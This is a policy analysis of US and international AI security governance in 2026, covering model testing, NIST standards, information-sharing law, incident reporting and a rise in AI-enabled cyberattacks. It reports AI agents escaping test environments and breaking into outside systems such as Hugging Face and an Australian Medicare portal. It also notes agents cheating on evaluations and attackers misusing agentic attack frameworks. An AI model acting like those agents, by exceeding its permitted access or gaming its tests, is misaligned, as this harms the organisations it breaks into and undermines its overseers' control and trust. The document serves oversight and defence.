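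Developers take part voluntarily, and Section 3 does not allow the government to require a licence or permit for releasing a model. But Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA would decide on its label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test without the developer's help. It will usually need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The label by itself doesn't oblige the developer to do anything.

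The order left several decisions to the agencies. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The researchers wanted the NSA to consider models that a company uses only internally, since companies often use their strongest models long before they release them. They also wanted outside experts to help with the testing, and warned that some evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time developers gave them. The order sets a maximum of thirty days, so a developer could offer less time.

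### Who has taken part

On 3 August a White House official said the government had completed the framework on time, according to The Next Web. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House kept it private. The order doesn't require publication, as Axios pointed out in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

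The government has not published a list of participants. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting about it on 4 August, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. By mid-October the administration said it had agreed on a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

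None of this shows that a developer has handed over a model under the new process. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that "we want access to all the models" but didn't say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The White House told developers that month that the programme would not include open-weight models. This is a large gap, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, even if a later test shows it is dangerous. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House also largely left open-source developers out of the framework's preview.

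The government had examined several models before the framework existed. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security. It also worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The controls on Anthropic's models may have put pressure on OpenAI and Google to cooperate, though both may have done so willingly.

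Developers may also hesitate to submit models for testing because the NSA, which would receive them, might want to use them for spying. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The order calls for limits on how the government uses submitted models, but outsiders can't read them while the framework is secret.

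A separate White House accord deals with developers' own safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the first deadlines. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a review by independent board members. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

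### CAISI's tests

CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, leads the government's unclassified evaluations. In May 2026 it signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). The government renamed CAISI in the autumn, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, says the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

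The centre is small for this job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) gives a figure of $15 million and considers even that too little for systematic testing. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In early November the head of NIST was still filling in as director. Two former officials said the government had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office, which could bring the centre more money but also make it harder to publish unwelcome results.

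ABC News also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress started asking why. CAISI did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, and NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. But both are Chinese open-weight models. A hospital that wants to know what attackers could do with the newest American models has to rely mostly on the developers' reports and on British tests.

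Even a published score can be hard to interpret. Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of the simulated 32-step attack. A model that stopped at step 17 every time would have the same average as one that finished half its attacks and stopped at step 2 in the rest, but the second model would be much more dangerous.

A simulation also can't show how a model would perform against a well-defended company, where security staff might notice its first few steps, disconnect a machine and change the passwords the model had stolen. This is why the two centres limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to poorly defended networks. But a model that fails the test may still be useful to an attacker, because a skilled person could help it past the step where it got stuck.

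AI agents also sometimes cheat on evaluations, a problem CAISI discusses on its research blog. If an agent finds a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score will overstate its ability to attack a real network. The scores are more reliable for comparing models that attempted the same test, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, than for predicting how many companies either model could break into.

### NIST's standards

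NIST also writes standards for organisations that use AI or need to defend themselves against it. Its Cybersecurity Framework lists the results that a good security programme should achieve, such as giving each user only the access they need. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a *Cyber AI Profile*, which applies the framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A bank could use it to check whether its plans for responding to a network break-in still work when attackers can do in minutes what used to take days.

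The profile describes goals, while NIST's *control overlays* are supposed to describe safeguards in more detail. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's large catalogue, such as keeping records of who used a system, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including chatbots, single AI agents and groups of agents working together. An overlay for groups of agents could, for example, explain how to apply ordinary rules about user accounts when the "user" is a program.

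Neither document binds private companies. Federal agencies already have to protect their systems with controls from NIST's catalogue, so the overlays could affect agencies and their AI suppliers sooner. For everyone else, the standards matter mainly if customers, insurers or courts start to treat them as normal practice.

### The October guidance on test environments

During the summer, models from several developers escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. On 16 October the NSA, CISA and NIST's centre responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, divided into five stages, for developers that train or test highly capable AI agents.

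| Stage | What the agencies ask developers to do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach, and get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and make sure the monitoring is reliable and secure |
| Respond | Keep and study the evidence, and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen the barriers before restarting the agent |
| Report | Work with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly |

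Suppose a developer is testing whether a model can break into a mock bank. The agencies recommend building the bank on single-use machines and telling the model exactly which machines belong to the exercise. They also recommend blocking internet connections, except, where possible, those on a strict list, and sending any traffic that has to leave through a monitored gateway. The developer should expect the model to find mistakes in this setup often, and should therefore have a fast way to stop the test.

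If the model reaches a real bank anyway, the developer should stop it, save the records, and tell the bank and the government. Senior executives should hear about the risks and then help decide whether to restart it, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson also reports that the agencies warn developers not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor their models, and encourage them to bring in independent auditors.

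The agencies define a "control incident" as a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. If a criminal tricks an agent into attacking a bank, that isn't a control incident under the guidance, because somebody instructed the agent. The agencies ask each developer to rate the severity of its own incidents, so two companies could rate the same event very differently. They leave further work on severity scores for later.

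Many of the measures refer to parts of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which should make them easier for security staff to apply. But the guidance sets no penalty for developers that ignore it.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The order attributes the growth of American AI to light regulation, and voluntary testing fits that policy. Under a licensing system, a developer might have to wait for a small government office to finish its tests, and the hospitals and software companies that wanted the model for defence would have to wait too. Developers may also be more open with officials who can't use what they learn to block a release. The Frontier Model Forum made a similar argument for keeping information sharing separate from compulsory reporting.

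The June export controls weaken both arguments. The government showed that it could already take a model off the market, and it has published no rule for when it will do so. In August, five Democratic senators complained about this unpredictability in a letter published by the offices of Senator Warner (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026) and Senator Gillibrand (2026). They asked for a public framework set out in law and argued that clear standards would help American companies and their customers. Even people who worry mainly about competition with China might therefore prefer a law to the current system. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

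Other critics want the law to bind developers. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for enforceable standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). Sexton points out that the United States already checks cars and medicines before they reach the public. Car makers have to meet safety standards whether they want to or not. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because a crash test gives much the same result each time, while a model's hacking ability depends on the tools and help it gets.

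AI developers can often choose whether to let outside testers in. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that METR had investigated one of the summer's incidents at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models, and nondisclosure agreements prevent researchers from discussing some of what they find. Testers working under these conditions may do excellent work, but a developer can avoid scrutiny by not inviting any.

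On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Six days later, she and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, sent a milder letter to the White House. According to CyberScoop's summary, they want the government to "mandate" standards, but in the passages Johnson quotes, they ask it to develop standards and test models, and they propose no penalties for developers. The senators want the standards to cover both the models and the places where developers build and test them.

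Senators Cantwell and Rounds also want CAISI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities, with help from universities and qualified private companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* lists money and technical experts for CAISI among their requests. Independent testers would spread the work, but they would still need developers' permission to examine unreleased models unless Congress changed the law.

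Compulsory testing would have little effect without that money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. With a budget of $10 million or $15 million and several new frontier models to test every few months, CAISI would probably miss many of its deadlines.

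Compulsory testing would be most valuable for the models that the voluntary programme misses, especially open-weight models from American companies. It would do little about Chinese developers, whose models CAISI mostly has to test after release. Giving CAISI more staff and allowing it to publish its results would help whether testing is voluntary or compulsory, and the government could begin publishing before Congress settles that question.

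## Legal protection for sharing and duties to report, to December 2026

American developers can choose whether to submit a model for testing. Similarly, most American companies that find a flaw in someone else's software or an intruder on their own network can often decide whom to tell. The main federal law on the subject is meant to make sharing this information less risky. The European Union and China require some reports.

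### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) traces the law to years of Chinese theft from American companies and to the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. The law covers two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as an address that attackers use or the method they use to steal passwords. A *defensive measure* is something that detects, blocks or reduces a threat, such as a rule that filters out a malicious email.

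A company that shares either kind for security purposes gets four main protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing or receiving the information, provided it followed the law's rules.
- It can exchange the information with competitors without breaking antitrust law, though fixing prices or dividing up markets remains illegal.
- The government can't release the information in answer to a public records request, and the company keeps any trade secret rights in it.
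- Regulators can't use the information to take action against the company's lawful activities.

In return, the company must look for and remove any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat before sharing. For example, a bank reporting an email that tricked its staff can include the sender's address and the malicious link, but should normally leave out the names of the employees who received it.

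The law protects only the act of sharing, so customers could still sue the bank over the break-in if it had stored their records carelessly. The law also doesn't require anyone to share information, or to warn others after receiving a warning.

### Whether a flaw found by AI qualifies

The law's definition of an indicator explicitly includes security vulnerabilities, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a model found them. A company should therefore qualify for the law's protection if it uses Claude to find a flaw in a supplier's software and tells the supplier to help protect the systems that run it.

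Protection from lawsuits is less certain for reports to the government because a company generally has to use the process that the Department of Homeland Security set up for this purpose. It is unclear whether a report to Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, meets that condition. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, as one of the clearinghouse's managers, along with the Treasury and the Department of War. But Wiley advises companies to check whether taking part qualifies for the law's protections. If they are unsure, the clearinghouse's own terms might protect them.

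The law doesn't clearly cover some other kinds of AI information. It covers ways of defeating a "security control", meaning a safeguard for a computer system and its data. A jailbreak that makes a model reveal a user's private files probably qualifies, but one that makes the model write malicious software may not, because the model's own system and data are unharmed. News that a new model is much better at hacking doesn't describe a particular threat, so the law probably doesn't cover it. Developers who exchange such news have to rely on ordinary antitrust law, which helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum has asked for clearer guidance.

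Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat information. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what defenders need for AI. But he would like Congress to add others, such as one for *distillation attacks*, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission.

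### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress originally passed the law for ten years. Since that term ended, it has extended the law for short periods through provisions attached to spending bills. The table's dates come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) and the other reports on the extensions.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
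| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

Companies could still share information during a lapse, but the law did not protect new sharing. A security team that would normally send a warning immediately might first have to ask a lawyer.

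The long-term extension has support from both parties and from the Trump administration, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants the bill to also stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is mainly about CISA, the agency, which under President Biden tried to influence how those companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The sharing law has the same initials but doesn't deal with social media posts, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the two. Paul may understand the difference and be using a bill that others badly want as leverage to get the limits he wants on federal officials.

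On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the bill included an extension and the Senate version did not. The groups argued that AI leaves less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders have to share information faster, and that their speed "depends on the legal certainty" the law provides. There is good evidence that AI shortens this time and that defenders need to share faster as a result. The groups offered little evidence that their speed depends on the law, although it is plausible that legal checks slow down a warning.

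A ten-year extension of the existing text would also give Congress less reason to update the law's definitions. Daniel prefers a medium-term extension that gives lawmakers time to revise the definitions.

On 8 December, three days before the law was due to expire, the House introduced another temporary spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A longer extension may be easier after Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to replace Paul as chair, co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the law for ten years without changes.

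The day before the House bill appeared, the White House told regulators to review their policies on security flaws and incidents and to encourage companies to share more information (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators can promise to be lenient with companies that come forward, but they can't replace the law's protection from private lawsuits.

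### What the audits found

The law required Homeland Security to build a system that passes indicators between computers automatically, so that a company's defences could block an address minutes after another company reported it. CISA runs the system. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation in 2022 was the lowest since 2017. One federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and CISA had no plan for recruiting and keeping contributors.

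The law was fully in force throughout those years, so legal protection evidently wasn't enough to keep people using the feed.

Another reason may be that much of what the feed delivered was not useful. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) examined 2023 and 2024. It found that the Treasury's security operations centre, which defends the department's own networks, chose not to use CISA's feed because it contained too many indicators that staff could not act on. An updated version had not solved the problem. The centre instead got Homeland Security's indicators through a separate service that combines several sources.

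The centre also complained that some partners sent "inaccurate, sloppy and/or unspecific" reports, and that others passed on warnings without checking them. When its staff investigated, some of the supposed threats turned out to be harmless. Open-source maintainers have much the same complaint about unchecked reports of software flaws.

The auditors nevertheless judged the Treasury's sharing adequate. Over the two years, the operations centre issued four warnings of its own, and the office that works with banks sent 118 notices and reports. Most of the 118 carried a marking that forbids recipients to share them beyond their organisation and its clients. The office also started its own automated feed for financial companies in May 2024.

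This sharing could be slow. The operations centre gave one of the four warnings to the banking office on 30 December 2024, but the office did not send the resulting notice to financial companies until 3 January 2025. Four days over a holiday may be reasonable for a government office, but it is a long time if an attacker is using AI to try the same method on many banks at once.

According to the audit, the banking office had said in earlier years that private companies were reluctant to share because they feared misuse of sensitive information. The office reported no such reluctance in 2023 and 2024, after it adopted a written agreement on how federal financial agencies would treat the information. This is only one office's account of its own partners, but it suggests that a clear promise about how officials will use information can make companies more willing to share, even when the law stays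 the same.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has published two relevant reports. *Cybersecurity* (2025), published in July, found that the policies and actions under the law had "positively contributed" to sharing. It based this finding mostly on whether agencies had written the required procedures, removed personal information and passed on warnings in time. These criteria do not show whether anyone used the warnings.

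GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), released in November, draws on interviews, published research and a multi-day meeting of experts. Multiple experts said insufficient data sharing and inconsistent regulation were among the main difficulties for defenders who use AI. GAO lists 16 steps policymakers could take, including better sharing of threat information and more consistent security requirements. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. GAO describes long-term liability protection as an option but doesn't mention that the existing law was about to expire.

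### Did the lapses reduce sharing?

None of these reports shows that the lapses affected the amount of sharing. The inspector general's figures end in 2022, the Treasury audit ends in 2024, and GAO's first report came out before the first lapse. GAO's second report gives experts' opinions but doesn't compare how much was shared before, during and after a lapse.

People in the industry disagree about the effect on sharing. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, said that expiry was "likely to cause other industries to pull back on sharing", according to American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*. She was particularly worried that suppliers such as Microsoft and Google might tell banks less. Daniel, whose organisation exists to share this information, said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term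 extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that were not already sharing from starting.

Daniel's account is better evidence because he described what had happened, while Hogsett made a prediction. But Daniel's members had already signed up to share with each other and probably had contracts and habits that would survive a short lapse. A hospital considering its first report to a competitor might behave differently, and Daniel would be less likely to hear about it.

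Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse began and ended with a federal government shutdown, when CISA had already lost many of its staff. If companies received fewer warnings that October, either the staff losses or the lapse in the law could explain it. The second lapse lasted only a few days. The most likely effect is a modest one on newcomers and cautious companies, and CISA could test this by publishing monthly counts of participants and useful indicators.

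### Who has to report, and when

The table compares three sets of compulsory rules. The American one is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | A manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report later | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
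| China's rules on flaws, since September 2021 | A company learns of a flaw in its product, even if nobody is using it | 2 days | The industry ministry |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | An infrastructure company suffers a substantial incident or pays a ransom | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom | CISA |

Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a manufacturer's network equipment, and no attacker is using it. The manufacturer would have to report the flaw in China within two days, but would have no duty to report it under the EU's reporting rules or CIRCIA. If attackers then used the flaw to shut down a power company, the manufacturer would have to warn European officials within 24 hours, and an American power company would have to report the attack to CISA under CIRCIA.

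The EU's rules apply to most products with software in them, including those already on sale. Manufacturers file reports through a single platform, which delivers each one to both ENISA and the national team, so they don't have to report to every country separately. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Manufacturers also have to tell affected users. Breaking the rules can lead to large fines, although organisations that support open-source projects are exempt from them.

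CIRCIA's reporting duties can't begin until CISA issues a final rule that defines exactly who must report. The agency's 2024 draft would have covered more than 300,000 organisations. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then expected to finish by September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule has been under White House review since 1 October. On 10 November, while the review continued, CISA added more questions about attackers' methods to its voluntary incident reporting form (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

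In the United States, banks already have to tell their regulators about the most serious incidents within 36 hours, and publicly listed companies have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. But there is still no general federal duty for water companies or hospitals to report attacks to CISA. CIRCIA would give CISA a much more complete count of attacks, but it might not show how many involved AI, because victims often can't tell.

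### What a government might do with an early report

A government that learns of an unpatched flaw can warn the people at risk or let its intelligence agencies exploit it. China's reporting rules cause the most concern because they apply to flaws that no attacker has found, and their two-day deadline is rarely long enough to write and distribute a patch.

In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that software flaws reported to China's industry ministry could reach an office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that China's compulsory reporting rules might explain why Chinese groups were using more zero-days. The timing fits, but these groups were also becoming more skilled, and nobody outside the Chinese government can show that a particular attack began with a compulsory report.

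The Chinese rules also bar companies and researchers from giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese AI company whose model found a flaw in OpenSSL could therefore report it to OpenSSL, but might break the rules by sending it to CERT/CC or an industry group such as Akrites. This makes it harder to remove duplicate reports across countries just as Chinese models are becoming good at finding flaws.

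Dozens of security experts raised a similar fear about the EU's law in an open letter in October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating it. They warned that governments would hold a collection of unrepaired flaws, which spies might use and hackers might steal. The final law lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional cases, which addresses only part of the fear.

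The EU's narrower reporting trigger is still much better than China's. Once criminals are using a flaw, keeping it secret protects users much less, and a quick warning can help them. Reporting the flaw may reveal it to another government, but users are already in danger. Requiring early reports of every flaw that AI finds would be harder to justify, because officials would receive thousands that attackers may not know about.

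The 2015 American law limits how agencies can use what companies share. Agencies can use it to protect computers, identify threats and flaws, respond to serious dangers such as terrorism, and prosecute certain crimes. The list doesn't include using a flaw to spy on foreign computers. That omission should reassure companies, but they have no practical way to check what an intelligence agency does with a report. The limits apply only to information shared under the law.

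### Who learned of the OpenAI agents' break-ins

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without orders from a criminal or a spy. Most reporting rules were not written with such incidents in mind, and they put the duty to report on the victim.

In July, OpenAI's models got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's internal security tests. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and OpenAI said publicly that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

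The 2015 law did not require OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the government. CIRCIA was not in force, and it would require a report from the victim, Hugging Face, if the final rule covered companies like it. The EU's reporting duty for products began two months later. Privacy laws might have required a report if the datasets contained personal information, but mainly from the company that held the data.

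The Australian case shows the weakness of these rules more clearly. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

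Australia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report the most serious attacks within 12 hours, and organisations that hold personal information to report serious data breaches. These duties apply only once the operator or organisation learns of the attack or breach. Officials who didn't know about the break-in could not report it, and these rules did not require OpenAI to tell them.

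Some laws do require AI developers to report incidents. Since January 2026, California has required them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can also qualify, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by severe harm to people, property or infrastructure. Neither break-in is likely to have met these definitions.

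The American guidance of October 2026 comes closest to dealing with such cases. Under it, developers should work with anyone affected and notify the government, but compliance is voluntary and the guidance came after both incidents. A developer may also have a strong reason not to tell the victim, because doing so means admitting that its agent entered a system without permission. The 2015 law would not protect the developer from a lawsuit over the break-in.

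A better rule would require developers to tell the victim within a fixed time of discovering that their agent has entered someone else's system, even if the damage seems small. The victim can usually judge the damage better than the developer can, and may need to change passwords or check its records before anyone knows how serious the incident was. The rule would not help if a developer failed to notice what its agent had done, so developers would also have to keep good records and check them.

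## August to December 2026: Attacks increase and agencies respond

In August 2026, OpenAI led an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into a month earlier, signed it, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported the letter on 27 August. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories, while TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* counted more than 150, probably because organisations kept joining.

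The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. By the end of November, CISA had responded to such attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies.

### What the letter asked for

The letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, has a separate list of requests for each of four groups.

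| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make security an urgent job for senior leaders, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first without disrupting essential services, and set higher standards for software |
| Security companies and technology partners | Keep testing defences against the strongest models, help infrastructure operators install AI tools, and share threat information |
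| Governments | Strengthen existing channels for sharing, pay to defend essential services, widen access to restricted models, and impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier developers | Give poorly funded defenders access to models, money, training and practical help, and make AI agents traceable |

The signatories set no deadlines or funding amounts. They suggested judging progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work, but named nobody to collect this information.

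CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* collected criticism from people in the security industry. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies that earn billions from security don't offer free threat information to everyone and free services to towns that can't pay. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, saw "a little bit" of an industry announcing an emergency so that governments would buy its products. Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected AI developers of trying to distract from their failure to control their own agents.

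Many signatories do have a conflict of interest, since they sell the tools they recommend. But their forecast was right, so their motives are a poor reason to ignore the warning. Strand's complaint is more useful because it gives a standard for judging the signatories: how much help they provide at their own expense.

### How much attacks have increased

Many of the warnings that followed concerned *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that direct AI agents through the stages of a break-in. A person sets the goal, and the agents carry out much of the attack. The best known, ARTEX, is a free tool for testing an organisation's defences. Attackers were misusing it within weeks of its July release, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026).

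The table compares five reports of attacks. The Japanese figures come from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), and the British statement from CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) cites the estimates that firms hired to deal with break-ins gave Reuters. The American agencies' statements come from CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) and Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

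| Source | What it reported | Evidence of AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's privacy regulator | 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring | The count covers all such breaches, though many may involve AI |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 24 November | "A marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September | It described attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models |
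| Incident response firms, 30 November | 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier | The count covers all breaches |
| CISA, 30 November | "Numerous incidents" | All involved agentic frameworks |
| FBI, 5 December | Campaigns around the world since at least October | All used AI, but the FBI named no victims |

The clearest count comes from Japan, where the regulator received about 52 reports a day in early October, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Reports may have risen more than attacks did, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report. News of other attacks may also have prompted organisations to check their systems and find older break-ins.

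CISA and the FBI have better evidence that AI was involved, but give no totals. A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI published technical traces, including 102 internet addresses and signs of ARTEX use. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces, which they could not do with Anthropic's 2025 report on Chinese spies.

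AI's role also varies between attacks. On 19 August the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned about attackers who were preparing to break into Siemens controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other industrial machines. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers used AI to write their attack programs but relied on known flaws. In the ARTEX campaigns, AI agents also carried out the attacks, but people chose the targets and supervised.

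Many recent break-ins may not have involved AI. Greig lists breaches at the Departments of Defense, Justice and Agriculture, among others, without saying which ones did. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's financial crimes unit also took systems offline in late November after an intruder got in. Nothing suggests that the intruder reached Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the Treasury manages, but the break-in illustrates the danger of storing details of unrepaired flaws there.

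Attacks almost certainly increased in the autumn, because official bodies in several countries and private firms noticed it at about the same time. Greater use of AI is the most likely main cause. The size of the increase is much less certain, and the Japanese figure is too unusual to apply to other countries.

Removing ARTEX from GitHub, the site that hosted its code, on 8 October did little to stop its spread. People who already had copies could keep using and sharing them, as they can with open-weight models. ThreatRoundup reports that a search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control pages, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

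### How attackers can be early on average

Security companies measure *time to exploit*, the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Mandiant's 2026 average was minus seven days, which means the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

An attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days, so a few zero-days that attackers used long before the patch can pull the average below zero, even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first use two flaws 60 and 10 days before their patches, and three others 5, 10 and 20 days after. The average is minus seven days, but a company that installed every patch within three days would still have fixed three of the five flaws before attackers first used them.

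Fast patching is therefore still useful despite Mandiant's figure, but it isn't enough, because no deadline for users would have helped with the first two flaws. Those users needed other defences, such as keeping the vulnerable system off the internet. Mandiant published the figure in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it doesn't measure how newer models have changed the timing.

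### What the agencies advised

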